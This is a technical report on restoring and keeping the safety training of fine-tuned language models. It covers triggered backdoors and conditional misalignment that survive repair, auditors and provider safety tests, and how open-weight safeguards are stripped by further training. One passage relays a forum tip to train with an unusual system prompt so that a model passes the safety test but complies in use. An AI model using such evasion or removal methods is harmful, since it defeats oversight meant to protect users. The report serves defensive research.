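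### Why a hidden behaviour can survive

Providers usually repair a model by training it on ordinary harmful requests, then test it on the same kind of request. Both steps can miss a behaviour that appears only in unusual circumstances, such as a backdoor activated by a specific trigger. If no test request contains the trigger, testing with 33,000 requests is no more likely to find the backdoor than testing with 330.

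The gradient argument used earlier for harmless data also explains when a repair will carry over to triggered requests. If the model processes a triggered request much as it processes an ordinary harmful one, the gradients for refusing the two will point in similar directions, and the repair will make both refusals more likely. If the gradients are nearly at right angles, the repair will restore ordinary refusals but hardly change the triggered behaviour. The backdoors that Zhang and colleagues tested seem to have been of the first kind, but others may not be.

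In earlier research, further safety training removed some implanted backdoors but not others. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that it usually removes them, and that simple backdoors were nearly ineffective after one round. But one designed to persist kept a high attack success rate in Llama-2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo after several rounds. *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (November 2026), however, finds that each of the earlier attacks failed against either further safety training or a more advanced defence, and presents a new attack meant to survive both.

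A hidden behaviour can also arise without a deliberate trigger. Training a model on insecure code can make it misbehave in conversations unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code, then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The models could pass the standard tests for misalignment and still misbehave when a prompt resembled the code data, for example by asking for the answer as a Python string.

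They measured a similar effect after mixing the insecure code with the harmless conversations in a single dataset. When 20% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to less than 2.1% of ordinary prompts but to 31.2% of prompts with a code-like format. For GPT-4o, the rates were below 0.4% and 22.3%.

These experiments are only indirect evidence about safety patches, because Dubiński and colleagues measured misaligned answers in general, such as dangerous advice, and later trained the models on good conversations instead of refusals. They also found that such training often reduces misbehaviour even when the cue is present. But some of the bad behaviour survived training on 10,000 examples, a thousand times as many as Guo and colleagues needed to restore refusals after a short harmless fine-tune. A provider therefore cannot conclude from restored refusals that the model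 has lost everything it learned from the customer's data.

### An auditor for fine-tuning jobs

A provider could instead try to identify malicious fine-tuning jobs and refuse to deploy the resulting models. In October 2025, Egler and colleagues tested an AI agent for detecting such jobs. The agent, which used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, could read the training data, question the original and fine-tuned models, run safety tests and write code. It then gave each job a risk score from 0 to 10.

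In one study, an agent audited eight malicious and five harmless fine-tunes of OpenAI models, all built for the study, 20 times each. Some malicious datasets contain no single example that looks harmful, so basic moderation of the data does not catch them. With all its tools, the agent detected the malicious fine-tunes 56.2% of the time at a false positive rate of 1%. It caught each of the eight attacks at least once.

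Access to the customer's data greatly improved detection. An ordinary safety test alone detected 19.4% of malicious jobs at the same false positive rate. Detection rose to 35.6% when the agent could also read the data and query the models, and to 47.7% when it could adapt the safety test to what it had read, for instance by adding a suspected trigger to each request. An adversary can hide a trigger from a standard test, but the model must somehow learn that trigger from the training data, which the provider has.

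The 56.2% detection rate at a 1% false positive rate is fairly uncertain, however. The 1% is one false alarm in 100 audits of only five harmless datasets. Even if the audits were independent, that result would be consistent with a true false positive rate as high as about 5%. The 56.2% also comes from the best of nine combinations of tools. With a threshold strict enough to avoid the one false alarm, the same combination's detection rate was only 6.2%.

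Some of the alarms on harmless jobs were partly justified. Training on Alpaca can unintentionally weaken refusals, and a model trained on Kashmiri, a language with little training data, sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests. Egler and colleagues counted both as harmless jobs because they were trying to detect adversaries. They say subtle, unintended safety loss from harmless data remains a challenge for the auditor. A model whose customer did nothing wrong may need repair as much as a malicious customer's model.

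*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) tested a different kind of auditor on more than 200 models. The auditor found poisoned tasks and biased content with few false positives. But here too, changes from harmless fine-tuning were hard to tell apart from those caused by poisoning, and an attacker who knew how the audit worked could evade part of it.

### Base rates

Even an accurate auditor will mostly flag honest customers if malicious ones are rare. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 jobs are malicious. This prevalence is an assumption, chosen only to make the arithmetic concrete. An auditor with the reported rates would catch about 56 of the 100 and miss 44. It would also flag 1% of the 99,900 honest jobs, or 999. The chance that a flagged job is malicious would be:

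56 / (56 + 999) ≈ 5.3%

So roughly 18 of every 19 flagged customers would be honest.

| Assumed malicious jobs per 100,000 | Caught | Honest jobs flagged | Flagged jobs that are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 1,000 | 0.6% |
| 100 | 56 | 999 | 5.3% |
| 1,000 | 562 | 990 | 36% |

*Results of auditing every job with 56.2% detection and 1% false positives, at three assumed prevalences.*

With 100 malicious jobs, the auditor's false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 1,800 for half of the flagged jobs to be malicious. An experiment with only 100 audits of harmless jobs cannot establish a rate that low. If the true false positive rate were 5%, the auditor would flag 4,995 of the 99,900 honest jobs.

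An audit could still help choose which jobs to review more closely, since reviewing about 1,000 jobs is far easier than reviewing 100,000. A simple version of the auditor, which could only read the data and question the models, cost Egler and colleagues about $1 per audit, but it caught only 20.3% of malicious jobs at a false positive rate of 1%. Using the full set of tools costs more.

### Repairing every job or sorting customers

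Repairing every model removes the need to judge intent. It covers the 44 malicious jobs that the auditor would miss, as well as models damaged by harmless data, which even a perfect search for malicious customers would not find.

As a rough comparison using the same assumed numbers, blocking every flagged job leaves 44 harmful models in use, while repairing every job leaves 100 × (1 − r), where r is the fraction of malicious jobs on which the repair works. Repair leaves fewer harmful models if r is above about 56%. TRACE was far above that in its developers' tests, and the one-example repair was above it in some tests and below it in others. For both repairs, r is unknown when an adversary designs the data to defeat them.

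Repairing everything also affects all 99,900 honest customers, whereas blocking affects 999 of them much more severely. Repair does less total harm to honest customers if wrongly blocking a job is more than 100 times as bad as the average side effect of a repair. That seems likely for TRACE, which kept accuracy within 1.6 points of its unrepaired level after up to 30 epochs of harmless fine-tuning, although nobody has measured how often the repaired models refuse harmless requests. It is less clear for the one-example repair, which lowered the accuracy of an honest customer's model from 92.4% to 90.8% and raised unsafe responses from 1.6% to 3.4% in the tests by Zhang, Yuan and colleagues. In the earlier retest, it ruined a model for database queries.

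A provider could repair every model, then audit the repaired versions and investigate any that still look suspicious. If the repair and the audit failed independently, a repair that missed 10 of the 100 malicious jobs would leave about four undetected after the audit. The real number would probably be higher, because data that get past the repair by hiding a behaviour behind an unusual trigger may also be harder for an auditor to recognise. An audit can also find harms that a refusal patch is not meant to fix, such as insecure code written in response to ordinary programming requests.

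## Screening and safety tests at fine-tuning services

OpenAI and Microsoft both test a customer's model after fine-tuning and block it if it gives too many harmful answers. A customer whose model fails learns which categories of harm caused the failure, and then has to change the data and train again. This is a poor remedy for customers whose data were harmless, because they have nothing harmful to remove. They would gain the most from repairing the model, but neither company mentions repair in its guidance on these tests.

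### Screening the training data

A fine-tuning job begins when the customer uploads a file of examples. OpenAI has screened these files since it first offered fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo. CIO Dive reported at the launch that training data would pass through OpenAI's Moderation API, a classifier for harmful text, and through a second system based on GPT-4.

Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, also screens the training data. According to its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, it checks for violence, sexual content, self-harm and hate. If it finds harmful content above a set severity, the job fails before training starts and the customer isn't charged. This guidance covers GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, so Microsoft may treat newer models differently.

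Both companies sometimes reject data that developers believe is harmless. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer reports that OpenAI refused a training file for GPT-4.1 mini, although OpenAI's moderation model had flagged none of the entries even at a very low threshold. An Azure customer describes a similar problem in *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*. These developers may have misjudged their data. But OpenAI's rejection notice also covers files meant to produce a model that breaks the company's rules, so OpenAI may judge the file as a whole, which checking examples one at a time would not reproduce.

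The screen can also block a repair. A contributor to another forum thread, *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*, warns that OpenAI may reject a file that includes refusals, because each refusal comes with a request that the model should refuse. However, Zhang and colleagues repaired GPT-4.1 through the same service with ten safety examples. A provider that runs the repair itself can exempt its own examples from the screen.

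### The test after training

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, published the log of one job at OpenAI's service:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:03:20 | Training starts |
| 14:45:46 | OpenAI saves two checkpoints and the final model, and starts the safety test |
| 14:58:56 | The test ends and OpenAI enables the model |
| 14:59:03 | The job ends |

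*Main events in the log of a fine-tuning job, from Fraser and colleagues.*

OpenAI's safety test took about 13 minutes. According to the company's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide, the test covers 13 categories, including threats, instructions for self-harm and advice on committing crimes. Each category has a preset pass mark, and OpenAI blocks the model from deployment if too many of its answers in any one category fail. The guide does not give the pass marks or the number of test requests.

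Microsoft simulates conversations with the model and measures how often it produces harmful content, using the same categories as the data screen. Customers cannot change the passing thresholds. Microsoft keeps only the verdict, "deployable or not deployable".

Google Cloud describes a different process for its Gemini models. In *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, the only test among the steps for creating a job is an optional evaluation on a measure the customer chooses, such as fluency. Google may run safety checks that it does not describe there, but a customer following these steps would not learn whether the model had become less safe.

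Passing OpenAI's test is not strong evidence that a model is safe. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on harmful data through OpenAI's service before repairing it. They were able to query the fine-tuned model, and it complied with nearly all harmful requests. Unless OpenAI had exempted them from its checks, the harmful data passed the screen and the resulting model passed the test.

A customer can also pass the safety test without making the model safer. The forum contributor who warned about refusal examples advises developers to train with a very specific system prompt that is unlikely to resemble the prompts in OpenAI's test. The model may then refuse during the test but comply inside the customer's application. A backdoor creates the same problem, though here the customer may have no bad intentions. Microsoft tells customers to use the same system message in deployment as in training,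 because the model may otherwise perform differently. The provider has that message in the training file, so it could also run the safety test with it.

### Whether any provider repairs models

Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft says that it repairs a fine-tuned model, and Google Cloud does not list a repair among its steps for creating a job. OpenAI suggests using the categories a model failed to decide what to improve by retraining, and Microsoft tells the customer to review the data and resubmit the job, so both leave any repair to the customer.

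However, OpenAI may use more safeguards than it discloses. Fraser and colleagues trained GPT-4o mini on Alpaca five times with different random seeds, and on average the resulting models complied with fewer harmful requests than the original. The same data clearly increased compliance with harmful requests in the two open-weight models they tested. They infer that OpenAI applies additional safeguards, either during fine-tuning or when the model answers.

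Blocking unsafe models would not explain this result, because it would not make the others safer than the original. OpenAI could be mixing refusals into the training data, filtering answers or repairing the model after fine-tuning, and these would be hard to tell apart from outside. GPT-4o mini may also be less fragile than the open-weight models. The protection was still incomplete, since a version trained on Dolly answered one of the test requests with a death threat, which the original model had not done.

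A repair would fit between the creation of the model and the start of the safety test, at 14:45:46 in the log. It would add little delay, since both the one-example repair and TRACE are quick to apply. The provider could then test the repaired model and release it only if it passed. Also testing the model before the repair would double the testing, but severe damage found then could help the provider decide which jobs to investigate for malicious data.

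A provider needs to repair every version of the model that customers can use, because a customer could otherwise choose an unrepaired earlier one. OpenAI keeps a checkpoint from each of the last three epochs, and customers can use any of them. Microsoft's customers can also deploy the three most recent versions, or pause a job and deploy the model as it stands once it has been through a safety evaluation.

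Both services also let customers fine-tune a model they have already fine-tuned. Further training can undo a repair, so the provider would have to repair and test the model again after every job. With a patch like TRACE, the provider could store the patch separately, train only the customer's weights, and then add the patch back.

### How much safety scores vary

A test after repair is useful only if repeating it would give about the same result. Fraser and colleagues studied this with 150 fine-tuned checkpoints. They trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Alpaca and Dolly for five epochs, using five random seeds for each combination, and also trained Llama on answers it had written. They gave the models 440 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, a safety benchmark with 44 categories, and had another model judge whether each answer gave substantial help.

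The seed alone could change the score. After four epochs on Dolly, Llama complied with 73% of the requests under one seed and 82% under another, the widest gap in the study. Scores for the larger models that Cao and colleagues trained also varied with the seed, in one case by much more.

Some of the variation came from randomness in how the models generated their answers. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At zero, the model always picks the most likely token, while at 0.7 its answers vary between runs. When Fraser and colleagues tested the same model five times at 0.7, they got five somewhat different scores, and the spread was generally wider for fine-tuned models than for the originals. When asked to insult Asian students, a fine-tuned Llama criticised the user for the request in one run and produced xenophobic abuse in another.

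The temperature also changed the average score for Llama, which always complied more often at 0.7 than at zero. However, the ranges for different seeds overlapped so much that a researcher with only one fine-tuned model might have found the opposite. Mistral showed no clear effect. Since customers can usually choose the temperature, a model that passes a safety test at zero could be less safe in use.

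Longer training either increased compliance or left it at its already raised level. A service that releases several checkpoints could therefore overestimate the safety of a later one if it tests only an early one.

These experiments used small models, whose compliance rates were far above any plausible pass mark. Random variation shifts a 5% rate by fewer percentage points than a 75% rate, so the absolute gaps would probably be smaller for a repaired model. But GPT-4o mini also varied a lot between seeds in the same study, despite whatever safeguards OpenAI had applied.

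### Setting a pass mark after repair

OpenAI's requirement that a model pass every category makes random failures more likely. Suppose that a provider puts 100 requests in each of 13 categories and blocks any model that gives more than 10 harmful answers in one of them. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI's guide does not give its own. If each answer is harmful with probability p, independently of the others, then the number of harmful answers X in a category follows a binomial distribution, and the chance of a block is:

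P(block) = 1 − P(X ≤ 10)¹³

| True rate of harmful answers in every category | Chance of failing one category | Chance of a block |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.02% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 1.1% | 14% |
| 8% | 18% | 92% |
| 12% | 67% | nearly 100% |

*Results of an invented test with 100 requests per category and a limit of 10 harmful answers.*

A model with a true rate of 8% is within the limit everywhere, but the test would almost always block it. A provider that repaired models only until they were just under the limit would therefore still reject most of them. The test would rarely block a model with a true rate of 3%, so the repair needs to bring the rate well below the limit.

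The opposite error, passing an unsafe model, is more dangerous. A model that gives harmful answers to 12% of requests in one category and almost none in the others would pass about 33% of the time. If the customer could submit it three times, the chance of passing at least once would be about 70%. Microsoft does not charge for a training run when the model fails its safety test, so on Azure failed attempts would take time but little money. Retraining with a new seed also changes the model itself, so the customer might pass by getting a version that does better on the test.

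If the provider increased the test to 1,000 requests per category, with a limit of 100 harmful answers, the same unsafe model would pass only about 3% of the time. The provider would probably need this larger test only for models close to the limit. It could also combine the results of repeated tests instead of letting one pass cancel earlier failures.

A fixed pass mark has another weakness, which better measurement would not solve. A model whose rate of harmful answers rises from 1% to 5% has lost much of its safety training but would usually pass the hypothetical test. After a repair, it is more relevant to compare the model with the original on the same requests. The provider could require the repaired model to be about as safe as the original, and keep the fixed pass mark for models that were never very safe.

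The provider should also run the final test on requests it didn't use to choose the repair, which would give a fairer estimate. If it tries ten repair strengths and keeps the one with the lowest score, that score will partly reflect luck.

### When the test itself goes wrong

Surprising results can have causes other than random variation. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a developer reports that a dataset for GPT-4.1 mini passed OpenAI's safety test but later failed it with the same seed and settings. The examples paired questions about data analysis with plans for answering them. Someone replied that OpenAI had "rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again" and suggested waiting a day or two before retrying a rejected job.

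The reply points to a fault in the service, so the case is weak evidence about random variation. But the developer could not tell a fault from a stricter test or a less safe model. Microsoft warns that results can occasionally differ even with identical seeds and settings.

Other developers could not get a test result at all. In *Fine-tuning Safety Evaluation Error*, several describe errors in a test called refusals_v3, and one says the errors continued after OpenAI's update. In February 2026, a developer's job ended as "failed" after the same test hit an internal error on all three attempts. Several others reported the problem with unrelated datasets, including some they described as harmless. The problem returned later that year on GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4o mini, according to *refusals_v3 moderation eval failing on fine-tuning jobs again*.

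In the February case, OpenAI seems to have treated a model that it could not test as one that had failed. This is the safer choice, but a customer can lose a finished model for reasons unrelated to its behaviour, and a repair would not prevent that. If OpenAI used the test to decide which models to repair, it would also need to distinguish models it could not test from models that failed, to avoid repairing models that had nothing wrong with them.

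### Monitoring in use

A provider that keeps the weights can still monitor how customers use the model after release. It then sees real requests for the first time, including any trigger or unusual system prompt that the safety test missed.

OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes how the company classifies requests to GPT-5 and later models by risk. An organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests receives errors and a warning email. If it continues, usually for more than seven days, it loses access to the model. OpenAI can also hold back an answer while it runs more checks, or block a single end user if the organisation attaches an identifier to each user's requests. OpenAI says it currently applies these restrictions to suspicious activity in biology and chemistry.

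It is unclear how much of this covers fine-tuned models. OpenAI's guide to supervised fine-tuning lists only GPT-4.1 and its two smaller versions, which are older than GPT-5. OpenAI does monitor some use of older models, though. While Fraser and colleagues were testing GPT-4o mini, OpenAI warned them that it had flagged their account for political campaigning, almost certainly because of ten requests in the benchmark. They removed those ten and continued with the other 430, which included requests for help with crimes. They received no further warnings, but the model refused many of these requests, so this does not show that OpenAI would have missed successful misuse.

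Google Cloud offers content filters and a product called Model Armor, which screens for harmful content and for attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. Such filters can block a harmful answer even when the repair has failed, because they do not rely on the fine-tuned model to refuse. Repair is still useful because filters can miss things too, and an adversary would have to get past both the filter and the repaired model.

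Monitoring also lets a provider correct mistakes after release. If the provider finds that a repair fails on certain requests, it can repair the model again or withdraw it, and every user gets the change at once.

### OpenAI's wind-down

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages. It barred new organisations on 7 May 2026, then on 2 July barred those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining organisations can create fine-tuning jobs until 6 January 2027.

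OpenAI will shut down fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini along with those models on 14 January 2027, so a customer who trained one just before the training deadline could use it for little more than a week. OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity to keep using them after that date.

OpenAI's stated reason for ending self-serve fine-tuning is commercial. In an email quoted in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026), it told developers that newer models follow instructions better and that "Prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster". The quoted passages do not mention safety. OpenAI now has little reason to add a step that repairs safety training in new fine-tuning jobs, although it could still repair models that customers are using.

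Other providers still offer fine-tuning. In February 2026, Microsoft extended fine-tuning of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for current customers, as announced in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026). Sawers notes that companies can still fine-tune Gemini through Google and Anthropic's Claude through Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models. Some of OpenAI's former customers may move to these services. Others may fine-tune open-weight models themselves, where no provider can require a safety test or a repair.

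### Services that hand over the weights

A provider can enforce a repair only while it controls which version of the model people use. OpenAI's customers reach their models through its API. Google Cloud gives customers an endpoint, an address they send requests to. Microsoft lets customers copy checkpoints between Azure accounts, but the transfer is within its own cloud.

Thinking Machines' Tinker trains open-weight models with LoRA and lets customers download the resulting weights, so it is not a fine-tuning service in the sense used here. A company like this can still screen the data and refuse to train on it. It could also test and repair the model before the download, but afterwards it could not monitor requests, withdraw the model or stop the customer from removing the repair. If customers could also download checkpoints from before the repair, they would not need to remove it.

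## When an adversary holds the weights

A fine-tuning service can repair every model before its customers use it, but someone who has a copy of the weights can skip the repair. Even an easy repair therefore mainly helps people who want a safe model. To restrain anyone else, a developer has to build a hard-to-remove safeguard into the model before release. Researchers have not yet found a reliable way to do this.

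### Skipping or undoing the repair

Suppose a developer releases an open-weight model and later publishes a safety patch for it. An adversary who wants help with harmful requests has three ways around the patch:

1. Decline the patch and run the model without it.
2. Go back to an earlier copy, if the developer now offers only the patched version.
3. Train the patched model until it stops refusing.

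The adversary can take the cheapest option, so the cost that the patch imposes is:

C = min(C_decline, C_earlier copy, C_retrain)

The first two options take no effort, so C is zero however hard it is to train the patch away. The patch raises C only if it is part of every copy the adversary can get. In practice, the developer has to build it in before the first release and not publish it as a separate file that the adversary could subtract. C then equals C_retrain, and the safeguard restrains the adversary only if C_retrain is high.

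Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) apply the same reasoning in *TamperBench*, their benchmark for open-weight models. They focus on safeguards that a developer adds before release, because repairs after fine-tuning require central control that the developer no longer has. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) similarly points out that access rules and filters cannot constrain someone who runs the model directly.

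Nobody can recall published weights, so earlier copies stay available. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. After an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have rolled back gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month, in the same way. OpenAI could publish a repaired version, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that such updates work only if downstream developers adopt them.

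Many downstream developers would adopt a repair. For example, a company that fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own support tickets and finds it has become less safe has good reason to fix it. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "safety regime", where the aim is to prevent accidental misuse, and distinguishes it from a "security regime", where motivated attackers exist. A repair that works well in the safety regime can be worthless against these attackers.

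In the security regime, one successful attacker may be enough. Few people have the money and expertise to fine-tune the largest open-weight models, but Tse and colleagues note that a professional team could strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. Suppose that 5,000 groups could do this, and that each independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so. These numbers are invented, but the chance that at least one group publishes a stripped copy would be:

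1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. A safeguard that stops most attackers can therefore still fail to prevent an unsafe version from circulating, although it might delay one.

### Whether cheap repair implies cheap removal

Guo and colleagues restored refusals with ten examples, the same number that Qi and colleagues had used to remove them from GPT-3.5 Turbo. This suggests a general rule that whatever makes refusals easy to restore also makes them easy to remove. If the rule always held, no easy repair could be tamper resistant, and developers of open-weight models could stop looking for one.

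A fine-tuned model usually still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, so removing or restoring its safety training does not require teaching it much. Both mainly change whether the model is more likely to begin its response by refusing or by complying. If the two probabilities are close, a small change to the weights can switch the model's behavior in either direction.

If a repair changes the weights by Δ, anyone who holds both versions can undo it by subtracting Δ. An adversary who has only the repaired version must find a suitable change by training. A short search is more likely to succeed when Δ is small, because an unsafe model is then close to the repaired one.

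But a short distance does not guarantee a short search. For a smooth, convex loss, the best method that uses only gradients can be sure of getting within ε of the minimum after about this many steps, in the version of the standard result that Rosati and colleagues use:

k ≈ √(2L‖θ₀ − θ*‖² / ε)

Here θ₀ is the starting point, θ* is the minimum, and L is a bound on how sharply the loss curves. Swapping θ₀ and θ* leaves the distance between them unchanged, but L can differ because repair minimises the loss on refusals and removal minimises the loss on harmful answers. If L were 100 times larger for removal, the bound on the number of steps would be ten times larger. The loss of a real language model is not convex, so the formula only illustrates how repair and removal could take different numbers of steps.

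Rosati and colleagues also built an example of a change that is quick to make but hard to train away. Their method, SpecDef, rewrites some of a model's layers so that its answers stay nearly the same but its loss has far greater curvature. At a high enough setting, ordinary fine-tuning wrecks the model instead of teaching it anything. Applying SpecDef to ten layers of gpt-oss-20b, a smaller relative of gpt-oss-120b, took less than 15 seconds.

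SpecDef is a poor substitute for a repair, though, because it does not restore refusals and it blocks harmless fine-tuning as well as harmful. Rosati and colleagues also prove that an attacker who knows enough about the defence can make training fast again, although this requires a linear increase in the model's size. The proof covers a broad class of defences that work by slowing training. Such defences could still prevent accidents, but they offer limited security against an expert.

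A model's training history can also affect how quickly it relearns something. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (October 2026), Rosati, Carbo and colleagues gave a small language model a fixed amount of training on one task at different points in a longer run. The later the task came, the faster the model tended to relearn it. If this carries over to refusals, a model repaired straight after harmful fine-tuning would tend to relearn the harmful behaviour quickly, because the harmful training is recent. A model trained safely from the start might take longer to break, even if both models refuse every test request.

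The symmetry argument makes it reasonable to guess that a repair that took little training can be removed with little training, but it doesn't prove this. A direct test would count the updates needed to remove refusals from a repaired model and from the original.

### Five rounds of removal and repair

*The Art of (Mis)alignment* reports the closest available experiment, which removed and restored refusals several times in the same model. The paper first compared six training methods for repairing Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B after different kinds of deliberate removal. The main repair data were 950 questions in 19 categories of harm, with a safer and a less safe answer to each question. Three language models then voted on whether the repaired models' answers to 1,900 harmful questions were safe.

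Direct preference optimisation (DPO) was the best method overall. It restored the most safety in Llama after four of the six kinds of removal, with some loss of general ability. The paper suggests that DPO did well because it learns which of two answers is safer, while methods that imitate the safer answer tend to copy its wording.

A second set of repair data, with 500 questions in 10 categories, restored much less safety. In one case, a LoRA repair with this set cut Llama's average ability score from 77.5 to 55.8. The paper attributes such drops to the model following instructions less well, including instructions about answer format, so some of the lost points may not reflect lost knowledge.

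Some repairs made Gemma-2 less safe, even though it started with strong safeguards. The original model gave unsafe answers to only 2% of the harmful questions, and most attempts to remove its refusals had little effect. The repair data may explain why three of the repair methods, including LoRA, weakened those refusals. A preferred answer in that data only has to be safer than the rejected one, so it need not be a refusal. Learning to imitate such answers could make a model that already refused nearly all harmful questions refuse less often.

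In the alternating experiment, the researchers removed and restored Llama's refusals five times, using the same training method for both steps. They did not use DPO, so the repairs were probably weaker than they could have been. With the 950-question set, the model tended to be less unsafe after each successive removal and less safe after each successive repair. Its ability scores fell modestly over the five rounds.

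With the 500-question set, the model became stuck in an unsafe state, which was much worse for the defender than a stalemate. The first repair reduced unsafe answers only from 74% to 63%. In later rounds the rate settled at about 77%, compared with 35% for the original Llama, and neither removal nor repair changed it much.

The researchers also ran a version in which removal and repair used the same questions and answers, with the preferred and rejected answers swapped. This gave the best repairs, but the two steps still did not reverse each other. The unsafe rate after removal fell from round to round, and the rate after repair rose. This is evidence against an exact symmetry, though from one model and one training method. Repeated training may also have made the model less responsive to further change.

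An adversary who holds the weights does not need to take turns in this way. If a repaired model is hard to break, the adversary can start again from an unrepaired copy. The experiment better describes a model that several parties train in turn.

### Repairing a model of unknown history

A company that deploys such a model may not know who trained it or on what data. It might, for example, download a legal assistant from a public platform because the model performs well on contracts. If the company repairs the model and offers it only through its own service, the company acts last and its users cannot skip the repair, just as the customers of a fine-tuning service cannot.

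However, the company knows much less than a fine-tuning service does. It has no training data to inspect, and it may not have the original model, without which it can't use repairs that reset weights to their earlier values. TRACE requires a patch trained for the right original model. The one-example repair requires only the model itself, though its results have been uneven.

The company may be able to recover some of the missing history. Casper and colleagues describe methods that reconstruct a family tree of models from their weights, and statistical tests of whether two models were trained independently. If the company can identify the original, it can compare how both models respond to the same harmful requests, and use repair methods that compare the two models' weights. Cryptographic records of how a developer trained a model would be more informative, but the developer has to create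 them.

Ordinary tests may still miss a backdoor, and so may a repair, and this company has no training file in which to look for the trigger. Casper and colleagues warn that open-weight models often go through many stages of modification by different parties, any of which could add a harmful behaviour. If the company does not need the unknown model's special skill, downloading the original from the developer would be safer. Otherwise, it can add filters and monitor requests, since it controls the service.

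The repair protects only the people who use that service. The person who uploaded the model still has the unrepaired version, and so does anyone who downloaded it.

### Tamper resistance

Restoration concerns how safely a model behaves now, while tamper resistance concerns how much work it takes to change that behaviour. Rosati and colleagues formalise the second idea as the number of updates an attack needs. In simplified form:

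τ(θ; A) = the smallest t for which L_harm(θ_t) ≤ ε

θ is the released model, A is a particular way of training it, and θ_t is the model after t updates. L_harm is the loss on harmful answers, which falls as the model becomes more likely to give them. Since an attacker can choose A, a guarantee has to hold for the fastest attack. The attack success rate after a repair is measured at t = 0, so a model could score 0% and still lose its refusals within a few updates.

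A useful definition also has to account for the capabilities an attack destroys. Hossain and colleagues look for the most harmful model an attacker can produce without lowering its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by more than 10%. Without this limit, an attack could appear to succeed by producing a model that agrees to every request but can no longer give useful help.

#### Early claims

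*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called TAR. During training, TAR repeatedly simulates an attack on the model and then adjusts the original weights so that the safeguard survives it. Tamirisa and colleagues called it the first method to withstand their rigorous tests, and took this as evidence that tamper resistance was tractable.

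Later that year, Qi, Wei and colleagues retested TAR and an earlier method called RepNoise, which is designed to turn a model's internal representations of harmful answers into noise. Both were far more fragile than the original evaluations had suggested. Ordinary changes to the attack, including a different random seed, were enough to overturn their conclusions.

#### Results in 2026

Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, searching for the most effective version of each. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT, which is based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. Every model's highest score was above 0.74, including those of five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with defences added by other researchers.

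| Version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct | MMLU-Pro before tampering | Worst harmfulness after tampering |
|---|---|---|
| No added defence | about 0.45 | 0.88 |
| CRL | about 0.45 | 0.87 |
| TAR | about 0.18 | 0.76 |

*Results for the undefended model and two defended versions, from Hossain and colleagues.*

TAR lowered the worst score somewhat, but the defended model had lost more than half of its MMLU-Pro score before any attack. CRL, which trains a model to keep its representations of harmful and harmless content apart, gave almost no protection against deliberate tampering. It helped more against accidental loss of safety training. After harmless fine-tuning, the model's average harmfulness was 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model.

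Larger models were no harder to tamper with. In preliminary tests with one kind of attack, Llama-3 70B reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for Llama-3 8B.

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, explain why these defences tend to fail. They reviewed fifteen and found that each assumes a limited attacker, for example by simulating only a short attack or considering only small changes to the weights. The developer has to choose a defence before release, whereas the attacker sees the released model before deciding how long to train. The developer can simulate longer attacks, but the attacker can train past the point where the simulation stopped.

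They tested this by applying six defences to four models and continuing the same attack well beyond its early stages. All 72 runs ended with a more harmful model than the one released. In the runs with the largest updates on Llama-3.1-8B, the defended models finished with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model. By then the defences had made almost no difference.

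One combination did hold: a defence called VAA kept the harmfulness of Zephyr-7B, a fine-tuned version of Mistral, below 0.07 throughout. But the defended model started with an average score of 0.425 on four ability tests, compared with 0.664 for the original, a loss few developers would accept. Zloczower and colleagues ran each combination only once and cannot say whether VAA would survive a longer attack. In some other runs, the model became more harmful only while losing general ability, which may leave an attacker with a less useful model.

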